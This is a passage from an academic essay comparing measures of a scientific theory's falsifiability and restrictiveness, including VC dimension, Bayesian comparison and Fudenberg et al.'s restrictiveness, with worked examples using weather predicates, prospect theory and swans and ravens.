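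Glöckner and Betsch want journals to demand more precise theories. Under their proposed standards, authors would have to list the claims that make up their theory, phrase them so that they exclude some events, and specify which observations would count as a fundamental violation. They think individual researchers have little reason to do this voluntarily, because a vague theory is easier to defend.

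Their grading needs no probabilities or distances, but like Popper's ranking it leaves many theories unranked. The priority heuristic covers fewer choices than the theory about average payouts, but it may also predict how long people take and what information they look up. Glöckner and Betsch conclude only that a theory has some content of its own if it is more universal or more precise than its rival.

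### Who chooses the possible data?

| Measure | The possible data | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Every way of labelling a set of points | The labels and the range of points |
| Hard and soft falsifiability | Every yes-or-no result for *n* cases | The cases and the labels |
| Bayesian comparison | Every outcome of the experiment | The experiment, and the probabilities each theory gives |
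| Area | Every outcome of the experiment | The experiment and the weights of the outcomes |
| Model flexibility analysis | Every cell of a grid | The quantities and the size of the cells |
| Restrictiveness | Synthetic data that obey background rules | The rules, the weights, the distance and the baseline |
| Universality and precision | The situations and outcomes that theories mention | How to describe them |

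The wording of a theory no longer matters once we have chosen the data. Suppose we record whether a day is hot, rainy and windy as three yes-or-no answers. "Rainy" and "Minnesotan" each permit four of the eight possible results, so both have a hard falsifiability of 1/3. Both values stay the same if we ask instead whether the day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

Soft falsifiability depends on which questions we ask, because it counts how many answers a theory gets wrong. Take the theory that the day will be either hot, rainy and windy or cold, dry and still. Its hard falsifiability is 2/3 whether we ask the ordinary questions or Miller's. With the ordinary questions, every forbidden kind of day differs from the nearest permitted kind in one answer, and the soft falsifiability is 1/2. With Miller's questions, two of the forbidden kinds differ from the nearest permitted kind in two answers,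 and the soft falsifiability rises to 2/3.

Restrictiveness has the same weakness, since it also depends on how far apart two results are. Fudenberg, Gao and You describe the measure of distance as an important modelling decision that depends on the context. We could avoid this choice by ignoring near misses, but then the measure could not distinguish a straight line from a parabola, because each fits a vanishing share of the possible data. If we give credit for near misses, we have to decide which results are close to each other, and Miller's examples show that this depends on how we describe them.

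Still, these choices are easier to check than a choice of basic terms, because an analyst has to state them and others can repeat the calculation with different ones. Dropping the rule that better prizes or odds never lower a certainty equivalent raises the restrictiveness of prospect theory from 0.29 to 0.35. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the weights of the synthetic data, the score averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They call this variation quite small, but that seems to understate it, because the two-parameter versions of the theory scored 0.43 and 0.49.

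The experiment can settle some of the choices. The researchers who collected the data on certainty equivalents chose which 25 lotteries to show people, and their choice did not depend on the vocabulary of prospect theory. But a score based on one experiment may not apply to others. On lotteries with three prizes instead of two, the restrictiveness of prospect theory was 0.50.

The choice of data matters most when two theories concern different things. Earlier measures could not rank "all swans are white" against "all ravens are black" without an arbitrary choice. Suppose a bird reserve has ten swans and five ravens, and we record whether each bird has the predicted colour. The swan law leaves only the results for the five ravens open, so its hard falsifiability is 2/3, while the raven law's is 1/3. In a reserve with five swans and ten ravens, the scores are reversed.
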